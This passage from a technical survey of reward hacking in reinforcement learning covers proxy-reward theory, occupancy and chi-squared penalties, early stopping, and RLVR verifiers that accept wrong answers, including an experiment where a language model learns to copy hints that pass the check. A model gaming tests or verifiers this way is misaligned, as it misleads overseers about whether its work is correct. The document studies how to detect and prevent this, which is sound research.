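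A weaker correlation does not give a better guarantee, despite the factor 1/r, because the proxy gain in units of σ₂ cannot exceed √χ², again by Cauchy–Schwarz. The bound is positive only if the policy achieves more than a fraction √(1 − r²) of that maximum. The required fraction is 44% for r = 0.9, 65% for r = 0.756 and 95% for r = 0.3. In the table, the even mixture achieves 100% of the maximum and "always b" achieves 50%.

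The same inequality shows why chi-squared divergence handles extreme scores better than KL divergence. If the proxy has finite variance, a limit on χ² limits the proxy gain, whereas a KL limit may not when the proxy is heavy-tailed. In the previous section's example, a policy raised the probability of extreme scores from 10⁻¹² to 0.001 at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. The chi-squared divergence of that policy is about one million. (The proxy there has infinite variance, so its correlation with the true reward is not defined, but the difference between the two penalties is the same.)

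### When the bound can't become positive

The lower bound can rule out a loss without guaranteeing an improvement. Lemma A.3 in the paper's appendix shows that for every r between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which some policy improves both returns but the lower bound is never above zero.

The construction for r = 1/2 has a single step. The agent starts in state 1 with probability 2/3 and in state 2 with probability 1/3. In state 1, one action earns 1 under both rewards, while the other earns −1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy. In state 2, every action earns 0 under the true reward and −1 under the proxy. The reference policy picks each action in state 1 with probability 1/2.

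Always choosing the better action in state 1 raises the true return from 0 to 2/3 and the proxy return from 0 to 1/3. In standardised units the true gain is 0.82, but the theorem's lower bound on it is −0.60. The theorem uses the overall correlation between the two rewards, which is only 1/2 because of state 2, even though they are perfectly correlated within state 1, the only state where the agent has a real choice. Maximising the bound would leave the reference policy unchanged.

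For every r, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct an environment in which maximising the bound gives a policy that is optimal under the true reward. They found no general condition that separates such environments from less favourable ones, and relied on experiments to show that the method is useful.

### Long horizons

The usual penalty in language-model training compares the action probabilities of the trained policy and the reference policy in each state that the trained policy visits. Theorem A.5 shows that such a penalty can't guarantee an improvement in general. The theorem covers a broad family of divergences, including KL and chi-squared, and any penalty that increases with the divergence and shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

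The counterexample has four states. The true and proxy rewards are both 1 in state 1 and both −1 in state 2, and the agent can't leave either state. State 3 has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of −1, and state 4 has the reverse. The agent can move from state 3 to state 4 but not back. For r = 1/2, the reference policy spends 37.5% of its discounted time in each of states 1 and 2 and 12.5% in each of states 3 and 4. The correlation comes entirely from states 1 and 2, where the agent's actions make no difference.

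With γ = 0.99, the reference policy leaves state 3 with probability 0.01 at each step. If a new policy leaves with probability 0.02 instead, the share of time in state 3 falls from 12.5% to 8.3%, the proxy return rises from 0 to 0.083, and the true return falls from 0 to −0.083. The KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in state 3 is 0.004 nats, or 0.0003 nats averaged over all the states visited. Even with a coefficient of 100, the KL penalty is about 0.03, less than half the proxy gain.

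A larger coefficient only postpones the problem. As γ approaches 1, with leaving probabilities of 1 − γ and 2(1 − γ), the KL divergence goes to zero while the changes in return stay near 0.083. Small differences at each step add up to a large difference in where the agent ends up. The occupancy measure records that difference directly. In the example above, the penalty from Theorem 5.1 is 0.14, more than the proxy gain. (This uses the occupancy of states alone, which is enough when neither reward depends on the action.)

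The paper reports a similar pattern in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the proxy puts weight on the cost of insulin. One policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. Its action probabilities stayed close to the reference policy's, but the simulated patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

In standard language-model training, the two kinds of divergence are equal if the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action. If each token is a separate action, the two KL divergences are still equal, because exactly one sequence of tokens leads to each state. Tool use and conversations break this equality, because the replies an agent receives can be random.

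### Experiments

Occupancy measures are hard to compute in large environments. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the two policies' state-action pairs. Its output estimates the logarithm of μ/μ₀, from which they calculate a penalty to subtract from the proxy reward. The method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), alternates between training the discriminator and training the policy.

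They tested it in five environments: traffic control, glucose control, a pandemic simulator whose proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns, a small gridworld, and a language-model task. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, and standing in a sprinkler makes all of them look watered. In the language-model task, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward.

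All five proxies correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and training on each without a penalty pushed the true return below the threshold. The definition therefore covers these cases, though most were already known examples of reward hacking. The table gives median true returns over five random seeds, with the best version and strength of each kind of penalty.

| Environment | No penalty | Reference policy | Best penalty on action probabilities | Best penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
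|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Gridworld | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.94 | same as for action probabilities | not run |

The benefit of the occupancy penalty was clearest in glucose control, where it closed most of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. Penalties on action probabilities gave no improvement there. In the pandemic simulator, the occupancy penalty's gain was small compared with what was possible.

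The advantage of chi-squared over KL is less consistent. A KL penalty on occupancy gave the best pandemic result. In traffic control, a chi-squared penalty on the occupancy of states alone reached only −2.18, worse than either penalty on action probabilities. On the language-model task, the chi-squared penalty's main advantage was consistency across seeds. Another model judged the trained policies' answers against the reference policy's. The median win rate was 52.8% with chi-squared and 51.5% with KL, but across the five seeds it ranged from 52.0% to 54.0% with chi-squared and from 11.9% to 53.8% with KL.

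These results also depend on choosing the penalty's strength by looking at the true return, which a designer normally can't do. In traffic control, setting the penalty coefficient to a quarter of its best value lowered the median return from −1,150 to −54,350.

### Optimising against the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them.

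With the mean and variance fixed, each such reward consists of a constant, a fixed multiple of the proxy, and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The size of the remainder is fixed but its direction is free. In the worst case it points directly against the policy's change in occupancy. Writing g for the proxy gain in units of σ₂, the true gain in units of σ₁ is then at least

r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

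In the three-action example, exactly two rewards have the required mean, variance and correlation with the proxy: (0, 1, 3) and (0, 3, 1). The even mixture of b and c has a return of 2 under both, so its worst-case gain equals its actual gain, +0.53. "Always b" has a return of 1 under the first and 3 under the second, so its worst-case gain is −0.27, which is also its actual gain. The even mixture has the highest worst-case gain of any policy.

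A short calculation shows that this bound is always at least as tight as the one in Theorem 5.1 and has the same sign. It can therefore guarantee a larger improvement, but it guarantees an improvement only when Theorem 5.1 does.

Both bounds require the right value of r. If a designer assumed r = 0.9 in the three-action example, both bounds would imply a gain of about 0.10 for "always b", which actually loses 0.27. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from a sample of state-action pairs with known true rewards. In their experiments, they instead tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. This avoids using the true reward, but assuming a higher r usually raises the worst-case return, so the returns for different values are not directly comparable.

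In the same five environments, their method had much better worst-case returns than ORPO. In traffic control, its worst-case return was −268 in standardised units, compared with about −19,600 for ORPO. They also found that the original ORPO discriminator was undertrained, so the policy still visited state-action pairs that the reference policy never did. A correlation does not bound the true reward of such pairs.

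The comparison is closer on the actual true reward. ORPO did better in traffic control, the gridworld and the language-model task, and the worst-case method did better in the other two. In Liu and colleagues' run of the pandemic simulator, ORPO scored −12.84, below the reference policy's −12.01.

The trained policies also fall short of the theoretical guarantee. The reference policy's worst-case return is zero, so a policy that maximised the objective would have a worst-case return of at least zero. The policies selected for comparison had negative worst-case returns in all five environments. In traffic control, only two of the nine values of r gave a policy with a higher true return than the reference policy. Even r = 0.1 gave −1,428, compared with the reference policy's −1,004. Underestimating the correlation should be safe if the optimisation is exact, so the likely cause is error in estimating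 occupancy or in training the policy.

Liu and colleagues also tested a variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This assumption excludes many implausible rewards, and the resulting policies had worst-case returns of 0.20 in traffic control and 0.65 in the pandemic simulator. When the true reward could depend on a feature missing from training, the worst-case returns fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

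### Repairing the proxy

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses human comparisons of the proxy-optimal policy and the reference policy to correct the proxy, instead of keeping the policy close to the reference policy. The paper proves that if two successive rounds of correction give the same proxy-optimal policy, that policy's true return is at least as high as the reference policy's, so it is not reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' standard.

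This guarantee does not require a particular value of r or a limit on divergence, but it makes strong assumptions about the feedback. People must compare every pair of possible runs from the two policies without error, and they must judge each run by how far its choices fell short of optimal ones, not by the reward it collected. The corrected proxy must then agree with every comparison. The theorem does not show that the policy will ever stop changing.

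A separate result shows that the total true return lost during learning grows at most roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round goes to zero. The result allows noisy preferences but assumes that the true return is a linear function of known features. It applies to a version of the method that explores more than the one the researchers used in their experiments.

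They tested the basic version on the four environments other than the language-model task, with three seeds and simulated preferences. These preferences were noisy and based on each run's total reward, so they did not meet the conditions of the first guarantee. Policies trained on the repaired proxies still outperformed the reference policy in all four environments, and they also outperformed policies trained on the original proxy with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties.

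The reference policy matters less here because it only has to provide a useful contrast with the proxy-optimal policy. The method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network, whereas a divergence penalty would tie the agent to that network's behaviour. The repaired proxy can still be hacked, however. In glucose control, the true return eventually fell when training on the repaired proxy continued for longer than it had during the repair process.

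## Policies that training reaches

A policy set can contain many hacking pairs that no training run reaches. Training visits a sequence of policies, and if it works as intended, each has a higher proxy return than the one before. The true return then falls at some point in this sequence exactly when two policies in it form a hacking pair. Whether that happens depends on the two rewards, the shape of the policy set and the optimisation method.

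### Steepest ascent through the polytope

Karwowski and colleagues studied the path that steepest ascent takes through the polytope of visit counts. Each reward has a single direction in which its return rises fastest. Steepest ascent moves in the proxy's direction until it meets a face of the polytope, then continues along the face in whichever remaining direction raises the proxy return fastest. The path is therefore a series of straight segments that ends at a proxy-optimal policy.

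The angle between the true and proxy rewards, measured after the projection that removes shaping, determines how the true return changes on the first segment of the path. If the angle is below 90 degrees and the starting policy is fully random, the true return rises until the path meets a face. The path then turns, and the new direction can lower the true return only if the angle between the rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face. A small angle between the rewards therefore makes a fall in the true return less likely.

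In the three-action example, the polytope is the triangle of action probabilities. Let the true reward for a, b and c be (0, 1, 3) and the proxy (0, 1, 0.9), which is about 46 degrees away. Steepest ascent from the uniform policy takes this path:

| Point on the path | Probabilities of a, b, c | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.633 | 1.333 |
| edge where a has probability 0 | 0, 0.526, 0.474 | 0.953 | 1.947 |
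| end | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the first segment, probability moves from a to both b and c. Once a has none left, the only way to raise the proxy return is to move probability from c to b. Each unit of probability moved this way raises the proxy return by 0.1 and lowers the true return by 2. The proxy is about 5 degrees from the perpendicular to the edge from c to b, far less than 46 degrees.

The other proxies from earlier sections produce different paths. With (0, 1, 2.9), the path meets the same edge but then moves towards c, so both returns rise all the way to "always c". This path contains no hacking pair, although the proxy is hackable on the set of all stationary policies. With (0, 1, 1), the path stops where it meets the edge, at an even mixture of b and c, because every policy on the edge has the same proxy return.

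Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. Later segments are therefore closer to perpendicular to the proxy, so a smaller disagreement between the two rewards can make them lower the true return. This is how they explain why harder optimisation is riskier.

### Stopping early

A designer who can bound the angle between the proxy and the true reward can use this geometry to decide when to stop. Suppose the angle is at most θ, and training is about to move from policy A to policy B. Let φ be the angle between this step and the proxy, and let |R₂| be the length of the projected proxy. The proxy gain per unit of distance is |R₂| cos φ. A reward within θ of the proxy can make an angle of up to φ + θ with the step, and its return falls if that angle exceeds 90 degrees. Some possible true reward therefore falls exactly when φ is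 above 90° − θ, which is the same as

proxy gain / distance < |R₂| sin θ.

The rule is to stop before the first step that satisfies this inequality. (The inequality is reversed in the paper's pseudocode but correct in its Corollary 1.) If the gain per unit of distance falls steadily along the path, as it does in steepest ascent, the policy at the stopping point also has the highest worst-case true return of any policy on the path.

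With the proxy (0, 1, 0.9), the ratio of gain to distance on the second segment is 0.09 times |R₂|, so the rule stops at the edge for any θ above about 5 degrees. Stopping there keeps the true return at 1.947 instead of letting it fall to 1. But the rule would stop at the same place if the true reward were (0, 3, 1), which is only 36 degrees from the proxy. The true return would then be 2.05 at the edge, and continuing to "always b" would raise it to 3.

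A loose bound on the angle similarly lowers the true return. The proxy (0, 1, 2.9) is less than one degree from the true reward (0, 1, 3), and training on it to the end is harmless. A designer who knew only that the angle was below 45 degrees would stop at the edge, with a true return of 2.49 instead of 3. A bound that is too small is worse, because the stopping rule may then allow the full drop in true return.

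Karwowski and colleagues suggest that the designer could gather more information about the true reward at the stopping point, reduce θ, and continue training. They prove that this procedure reaches a policy that is optimal under the true reward if feedback can eventually make θ as small as required.

### How often the true return falls

Experiments tested these ideas in small simulated environments: grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and random MDPs with up to 512 states. Each environment had two random reward functions, one of which was the true reward. Mixing the two in different proportions gave ten proxies. The true return first rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

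In these cases, the researchers varied the strength of optimisation by changing a regularisation parameter that controls how random the policy is, rather than by following a training run in the usual sense. In one version they added a bonus for entropy, a measure of randomness, and computed the optimal policy for each size of bonus. The resulting policies range from nearly uniform to proxy-optimal, and the researchers treat this path as an approximation to steepest ascent. The 19.3% figure also depends on how they sampled the rewards. It shows that such falls are common in this family of problems, but it does not estimate how often real proxies fail, because a designer's proxy is not a random mixture.

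Most of the correlations are weak. In random MDPs, larger angles correlated with larger falls (0.29) and earlier peaks (−0.34). A higher discount factor correlated weakly with larger falls (0.07). The number of states made no significant difference. The correlation for the number of actions was only −0.06, although the paper calls this effect surprisingly significant.

The early-stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but it also lost a considerable amount of true reward. The table shows how much it lost when the researchers used the entropy bonus.

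| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a rewarded path | 41% | 36% |
| Grid with rewards at the corners | 29% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random MDP | 10% | 0.1% |

Stopping early sometimes produced a net gain. Among cases where true return fell, the break-even point on a fitted line is a fall of about a fifth of the full range of true returns, though the line explains only 23% of the variation. The rule suits tasks where avoiding a decline matters more than reaching a high return.

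### The choice of optimiser

Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to roughly follow a path of steepest ascent. In the three-action example, that expectation can fail at the first step. The original proxy (0, 1, 1) is 41 degrees from the true reward. The starting policy (0.05, 0.75, 0.20) has a proxy return of 0.95 and a true return of 1.35.

Plain gradient steps on the action probabilities are steepest ascent. They take probability from a and split it equally between b and c. Each unit of probability taken from a adds 2 to the true return, so the true return rises until the probability of a reaches zero, at (0, 0.775, 0.225).

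Natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's distribution, so rescaling the policy's parameters makes no difference. In a one-step environment, it changes the probability of action i at the rate

pᵢ · (R₂(i) − J₂),

where the bracket is the proxy advantage, the amount by which the action's proxy reward exceeds the proxy return. For this proxy, the advantage is p_a for both b and c. Both probabilities therefore grow by the same percentage, and the true return rises at the rate p_a(p_b + 3p_c), which is never negative. The path approaches (0, 0.789, 0.211).

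Softmax policy gradient applies plain gradient steps to the scores in a softmax table. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* gives the rule for this case: each score changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage. Each probability then changes at the rate

pᵢ · (change in the score of i − average change in score),

where the average weights each action by its probability. At the starting policy, this average is 0.02775.

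| Action | Probability | Proxy advantage | Change in score | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.05 | −0.95 | −0.0475 | −0.00376 |
| b | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.0375 | 0.00731 |
| c | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0100 | −0.00355 |

The proxy return rises at the rate 0.00731 − 0.00355 = 0.00376. The true return changes at the rate 0.00731 − 3 × 0.00355 = −0.00334, so it falls. Actions b and c have the same advantage, but b is almost four times as likely, so its score rises almost four times as fast. The score of c rises by less than the average, so its probability drops.

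The fall continues for the rest of training. Numerical integration gives the following values, where one unit of time is roughly one update with a learning rate of 1.

| Time | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 1.35 |
| 15 | 0.977 | 1.30 |
| 50 | 0.990 | 1.23 |
| 130 | 0.996 | 1.17 |
| 340 | 0.998 | 1.11 |

The gap between the scores of b and c grows at the rate p_a(p_b − p_c). Training slows as p_a approaches zero, but the gap still grows without limit, so the policy converges to "always b", which has a true return of 1. If the starting probabilities of b and c were swapped, the same proxy and optimiser would lead to "always c", which has a true return of 3.

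For all three methods, the true return changes at a rate proportional to a weighted sum, over actions, of the true advantage times the proxy advantage. The weight on action i is its probability pᵢ for natural gradient and pᵢ² for softmax policy gradient. For plain steps on the probabilities, every weight is 1, and the advantages are measured from the unweighted average reward. With natural gradient, the sum is the covariance of the two rewards under the current policy, so the true return rises as long as that covariance is positive.

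The first two methods behave well only for this proxy. With the proxy (0, 1, 0.9), natural gradient from the uniform policy raises the true return to about 1.80 and then lowers it towards 1. The decline begins when the probability of a is still about 3%, before the path reaches any edge.

The stopping rule still works here because the inequality applies to any two policies, however they were produced. The first softmax step gains 0.51 times |R₂| per unit of distance, which is less than sin 41° (about 0.65) times |R₂|, so the rule stops training immediately and the true return stays at 1.35. On the natural-gradient path, the gain is 0.95 times |R₂| per unit of distance throughout, so training runs to the end.

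Some errors in the reward can make the true return rise faster. From the same starting policy, softmax policy gradient on the true reward raises the true return at a rate of 0.18. On the proxy (0, 0, 3), which wrongly gives b zero reward, the rate is 0.28, because training pushes the policy away from b faster. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that an output with mediocre reward can delay training for an arbitrarily long time if it is more likely than the best output, so a proxy that underrates that output can raise the true return sooner.

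### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

The three-action example with the proxy (0, 1, 1) has the same structure as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way of training language models. In this method, an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, gives a reward of 1 to each response that passes and 0 to the rest. Action a corresponds to a rejected response, b to a wrong response that passes, and c to a correct one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses when such training raises the reward while making the model less correct.

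They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, and they call an accepted wrong response a hack. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The probability of a correct response is p(1 − q). Writing p′ and q′ for rates of change, this probability changes at the rate

(1 − q)p′ − pq′.

The first term is the gain from more acceptance, and the second is the loss from a worse mix of accepted responses. Correctness falls when pq′ exceeds (1 − q)p′. Exact gradient training raises p except where the gradient is zero, and there the policy stops changing. So whenever correctness falls, reward rises, and training produces a hacking pair if and only if the inequality holds at some moment. It holds at the start of the softmax run above, where pq′ is 0.0043 and (1 − q)p′ is 0.0008.

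Moya and colleagues then split the growth of the hacked share into two parts. Let s_H, s_G and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of hacks, correct responses and rejected responses. The logarithm of the ratio of hacks to correct responses grows at the rate

p(1 − p) · [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q|s_H − s_G|²].

The second term, called hack bias, is never negative. For given gradients it grows with q, so hacks that are already common tend to become more common. The first term, leakage, can have either sign. It is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses.

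In simulations with an initial acceptance rate of two thirds, correctness rose throughout when the initial hacked share was 0.1, rose and then fell when it was 0.3, and fell throughout when it was 0.5. With the share fixed at 0.3 and an initial hack bias of 1.2, changing only the features of the responses that the verifier rejected also changed the outcome. Correctness declined early when these features set the initial leakage to 1, later when they set it to −1, and not at all when they set it to −3.

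A designer who watches only the reward can't tell whether the accepted responses include hacks. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two worlds with the same verifier and the same model, one where every accepted response is correct and one where some are hacks. The training algorithm uses only the verifier's labels, so every prompt, response, reward and gradient has the same distribution in both worlds. Any alarm computed from this record therefore goes off equally often whether or not there are hacks.

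Even when hacks are known to exist, the record does not identify which accepted responses are hacks. For any division of the accepted responses into correct ones and hacks, swapping the two groups leaves the record unchanged, so a method that relies only on the record and labels a response correctly in one case will label it wrongly in the other. Likewise, no adjustment to training based on the record alone, including a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses, because an update that makes hacks less likely in one case makes correct responses less likely in the other.

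The argument resembles the no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues and has a similar limit. It treats every division of the accepted responses as possible. In practice, people have information about the task beyond the verifier's label, so a programmer can recognize a response that hard-codes the tests' expected outputs as a hack. The theorem rules out a guarantee for methods that use no information beyond the verifier's label.

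### Audits

An audit reveals whether an accepted response is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate the gradient of the probability of hacks, remove the part that lies along the reward gradient, and subtract a multiple λ of the rest from each training step. Removing that part ensures that the correction doesn't change how fast acceptance grows at that moment, so correct responses must replace any hacks the correction removes.

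If the audits cover every hack the model produces, a large enough λ makes hacks less likely and correct responses more likely. At the starting policy of the softmax run, any λ above about 0.16 is enough. With λ = 1, the probability of b falls at a rate of 0.038 and that of c rises at 0.041, so the true return rises.

They tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace six digits according to a table of rules and write a 12-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying it was a hack. They first trained the model on a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with 320 responses in all. The results table gives averages over five runs on test prompts.

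| Training | Accepted responses audited | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Verifier reward only | none | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Projected correction | all | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Correction without projection | all | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Correction without projection | a quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |

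When trained on the verifier's reward alone, the model learned to copy the hint almost every time. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses kept nearly all of the benefit of auditing them all, and took about 72 labels per run instead of 293.

The projection mattered less than the audits. It sped up learning, with 85.0% correct after five rounds compared with 65.6% without it, but did not improve the final results. This is not surprising, because with full audits and λ = 1, the reward gradient minus the gradient of the hack probability is the gradient of correctness, so the version without projection amounts to training on the true reward. The researchers also made each correction at least as long as the ordinary training step, which gave the audits a strong influence.

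The experiment was designed to favour hacking, with the model trained to copy the hint before reinforcement learning began. It confirms that the mechanism works in a real language model, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary training starts with hacks common enough to become dominant.

### The optimal policy

A learned reward can be very accurate on average and still have an optimal policy that does badly under the true reward, which matters if training continues for long enough to reach that policy. Suppose the training data for a reward model contain action a with probability 0.001, and b and c about equally often. The true rewards for a, b and c are 0, 1 and 3, and the learned rewards are 4, 1 and 3. The mean error on the data is 0.004, and a random sample of 1,000 actions has a 37% chance of containing no a. But the optimal policy under the learned reward is "always a", whose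 true return is 0.

A low enough mean error does rule this out. Let d be the smallest probability that the data give to any state-action pair, and let ε be the mean absolute error. No entry of the reward can then be off by more than ε/d. By the uniform bound from an earlier section, the learned reward's optimal policy falls short of the best true return by at most

2ε / (d(1 − γ)).

If the data distribution is fixed and covers every pair, this bound goes to zero as the error does. But for any given nonzero error, however small, some data distribution makes d so small that the bound is useless. In the example, the learned reward can rank a above c only if its errors on those two actions add up to at least 3, which requires a mean error of at least 0.003. For a language model, some responses are so improbable in the data that even the lowest realistic test error could not rule out a large error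 on them.

Training may take a very long time to exploit an error in the learned reward. Starting from the data distribution in this example, softmax policy gradient on the learned reward raises the probability of c to about 99% within 30 units of time. It learns about a at a rate proportional to the probability of a, which by then is well below 0.001. By a rough calculation, tens of thousands of units pass before a begins to gain on c. A designer who stops after 1,000 units would see a nearly perfect policy, although the optimum of the learned reward is the worst policy available.

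A slight change in the reward can also change the optimal policy abruptly, an effect that Xu (2025) studied for language models in *The Policy Cliff*. By the same uniform bound, the best achievable return changes only slightly. The optimal policy varies continuously with the reward when each state has a single best action, both for the given reward and for all rewards close to it. If two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the policy from one to the other.

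The proof adds a small amount ε to the optimal long-run value of one of the tied actions and leaves the other values unchanged, so that action becomes the only best one. The Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to its reward and the values of later states, then determines a reward function with exactly these values. This reward function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε. Even if the policy chooses at random among m tied actions, its action probabilities still jump by a total of (m − 1)/m.

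The proxy (0, 1, 1) lies on the boundary between proxies that make "always c" optimal and proxies that make "always b" optimal. As a proxy crosses this boundary, its direction in the triangle of action probabilities turns past the perpendicular to the edge joining those two policies, and the optimum jumps from one corner to the other.

Xu argues that ties are common in language generation, since many different responses can earn the maximum reward. A reward that checks only the final answer does not distinguish sound reasoning from a justification invented afterwards. A small penalty for length or bonus for format can then change a model's style abruptly. He also states that a policy that is optimal for an incomplete reward is not optimal for the complete one if, in some state the policy reaches, another action is equally good under the incomplete reward and better under the missing part.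 "Always b" meets this condition because c ties with b under the proxy and the missing part of the reward, (0, 0, 2), is higher for c.

Xu proves that adding an entropy bonus removes the jump, but the bonus also makes the policy more random. If the bonus has weight 0.1, each action's probability is proportional to e raised to ten times its proxy reward. Changing the proxy reward for c from 0.99 to 1.01 then raises the true return only from 1.95 to 2.05. The bonus keeps the true return from falling to 1 but also keeps it from reaching 3.

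Near-ties also slow learning, so even without a bonus, a policy in training does not jump the way the optimum does. With the proxy (0, 1, 0.9), plain gradient steps from the uniform policy reach the edge after about half a unit of time and "always b" after 9.5 more. With (0, 1, 0.99), the second stage takes almost 100 units. The optimal policy is the same in both cases, but a run that stops after ten units would end near "always b" in the first case and near an even mixture of b and c in the second.

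## What follows from the existence of a hacking policy

Whether an imperfect proxy is hackable depends on the policy set and what counts as hacking. The table lists the main cases. "Guaranteed" means a hacking pair exists for every proxy, or every wrong model, that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true one.

| Policies | What counts as hacking | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
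| All stationary policies, or any set that contains an open set | Proxy and true reward rank two policies in opposite orders | Guaranteed | Finite environment, Markov rewards, γ below 1 |
| Nearly optimal, nearly deterministic, or close to a given policy | Opposite rankings | Guaranteed | As above |
| A finite set, such as the deterministic policies | Opposite rankings | Possible, but some proxies avoid it | Visit counts not all on one line |
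| A network with too few parameters to fill an open set | Opposite rankings | Possible; guaranteed if the gradients of the two returns are linearly independent at some setting | Parameters can vary freely |
| Any set that contains an open set, with a correct reward and a wrong transition model | Model and true environment rank two policies in opposite orders | Guaranteed | Finite environment, γ below 1 |
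| Policies within a KL limit of a fully random reference policy | Opposite rankings | Guaranteed, but if the true reward is bounded, a tighter limit reduces the possible loss | Finite environment |
| Policies trained with a chi-squared penalty | True return below the reference policy's | Excluded if the lower bound on improvement is at least zero | Known correlation between the rewards |
| Policies on a path of steepest ascent that stops early | True return falls along the path | Excluded | Known limit on the angle between the rewards |

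Results that guarantee hacking assume only that the proxy's errors affect how it ranks policies. To rule hacking out, the designer has to know the correlation or angle between the proxy and the true reward, and estimating either one takes some information about the true reward.

### Hackable proxies and actual hacking

Skalse and colleagues wrote that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized", but also, in the same paper, that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The two statements are compatible if "safely" means "with a guarantee". Predicting that training will lower the true return requires an assumption about which policies training visits, and Theorem 1 includes no such assumption. In the previous section's comparison of optimisers, for example, plain gradient steps raised the true return and softmax policy gradient lowered it, even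 though both used the same proxy and started from the same policy.

The paper's practical advice is milder than the first quotation suggests. Skalse and colleagues noted in 2022 that developers, with some care, had usually avoided reward hacking. They recommended using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment. This advice makes sense even if hacking is rare, because if the reward can't guarantee that a policy won't hack, developers need evidence from the policy's behaviour.

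### The size of the loss

The theorems concern how two rewards rank policies, so they can't show that a loss will be large. Multiplying the true reward by 1,000 makes every loss 1,000 times larger without creating or removing any hacking pairs.

Skalse and colleagues suggest a graded alternative that counts how many policies the proxy misorders. To apply this to the three-action example, where a, b and c have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, we can draw two policies uniformly at random from the triangle of action probabilities. The proxy (0, 1, 1) misranks them if, from one to the other, the probability of b rises and the probability of c falls by between a third and all of that amount. The differences between random pairs of policies fill a regular hexagon, and the share of misranked pairs equals the share of the hexagon's area that lies in directions where the two rewards disagree, which is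 exactly 2/9 for this proxy.

| Proxy reward for a, b, c | Share of random pairs misranked | Limit on the true loss in a hacking pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2.9 | 0.4% | 0.034 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 22% | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0.9 | 26% | 2.1 |
| 0, −1, −3 | 100% | 3 |

Theorem 1 gives the same verdict on all four proxies, but the share and the loss separate the first from the rest.

But a low share of misranked pairs is not always reassuring. Suppose there are 10,000 actions, half worth 1 and half worth 0, and the proxy is correct for all of them except one worthless action, to which it assigns a value of 2. The proxy misranks only about 1% of random pairs of policies. Yet its only optimal policy always takes the overrated action and has a true return of 0, the lowest possible. Optimisation doesn't draw policies at random, so a useful count would have to weight policies by how likely training is to reach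 them. Skalse and colleagues make this point and leave the weighting to future work.

A separate argument is that small errors in a reward could be catastrophic because capable agents tend to seek power. Skalse and colleagues cite Turner and colleagues (2021), who proved that the best policy tends to acquire power under most rewards in most MDPs. Skalse and colleagues add that nobody had rigorously shown that this power-seeking leads to catastrophe when the reward is slightly misspecified. The argument also depends on assumptions about the environment and the agent's abilities that aren't part of the hackability theorems.

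### Narrow tasks and broad values

Skalse and colleagues argue that rewarding a robot only for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, is still risky. If the dishwashing reward is a proxy for a true reward that captures everything people value, the two will invariably be hackable. They infer that a reward function must encode broad human values or risk being hacked, though they caution against strong conclusions.

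The argument depends on the definition being symmetric, so that a policy with low proxy return and high true return can also form a hacking pair. In one example, a robot takes a single action. It can do nothing, wash the dishes, or take a third action. In the first version, the third action solves climate change. In the second, it washes the dishes slightly faster by flooding the kitchen.

| Action | Task reward | True reward, first version | True reward, second version |
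|---|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| wash the dishes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| solve climate change | 0 | 100 | – |
| flood the kitchen | 1.1 | – | −50 |

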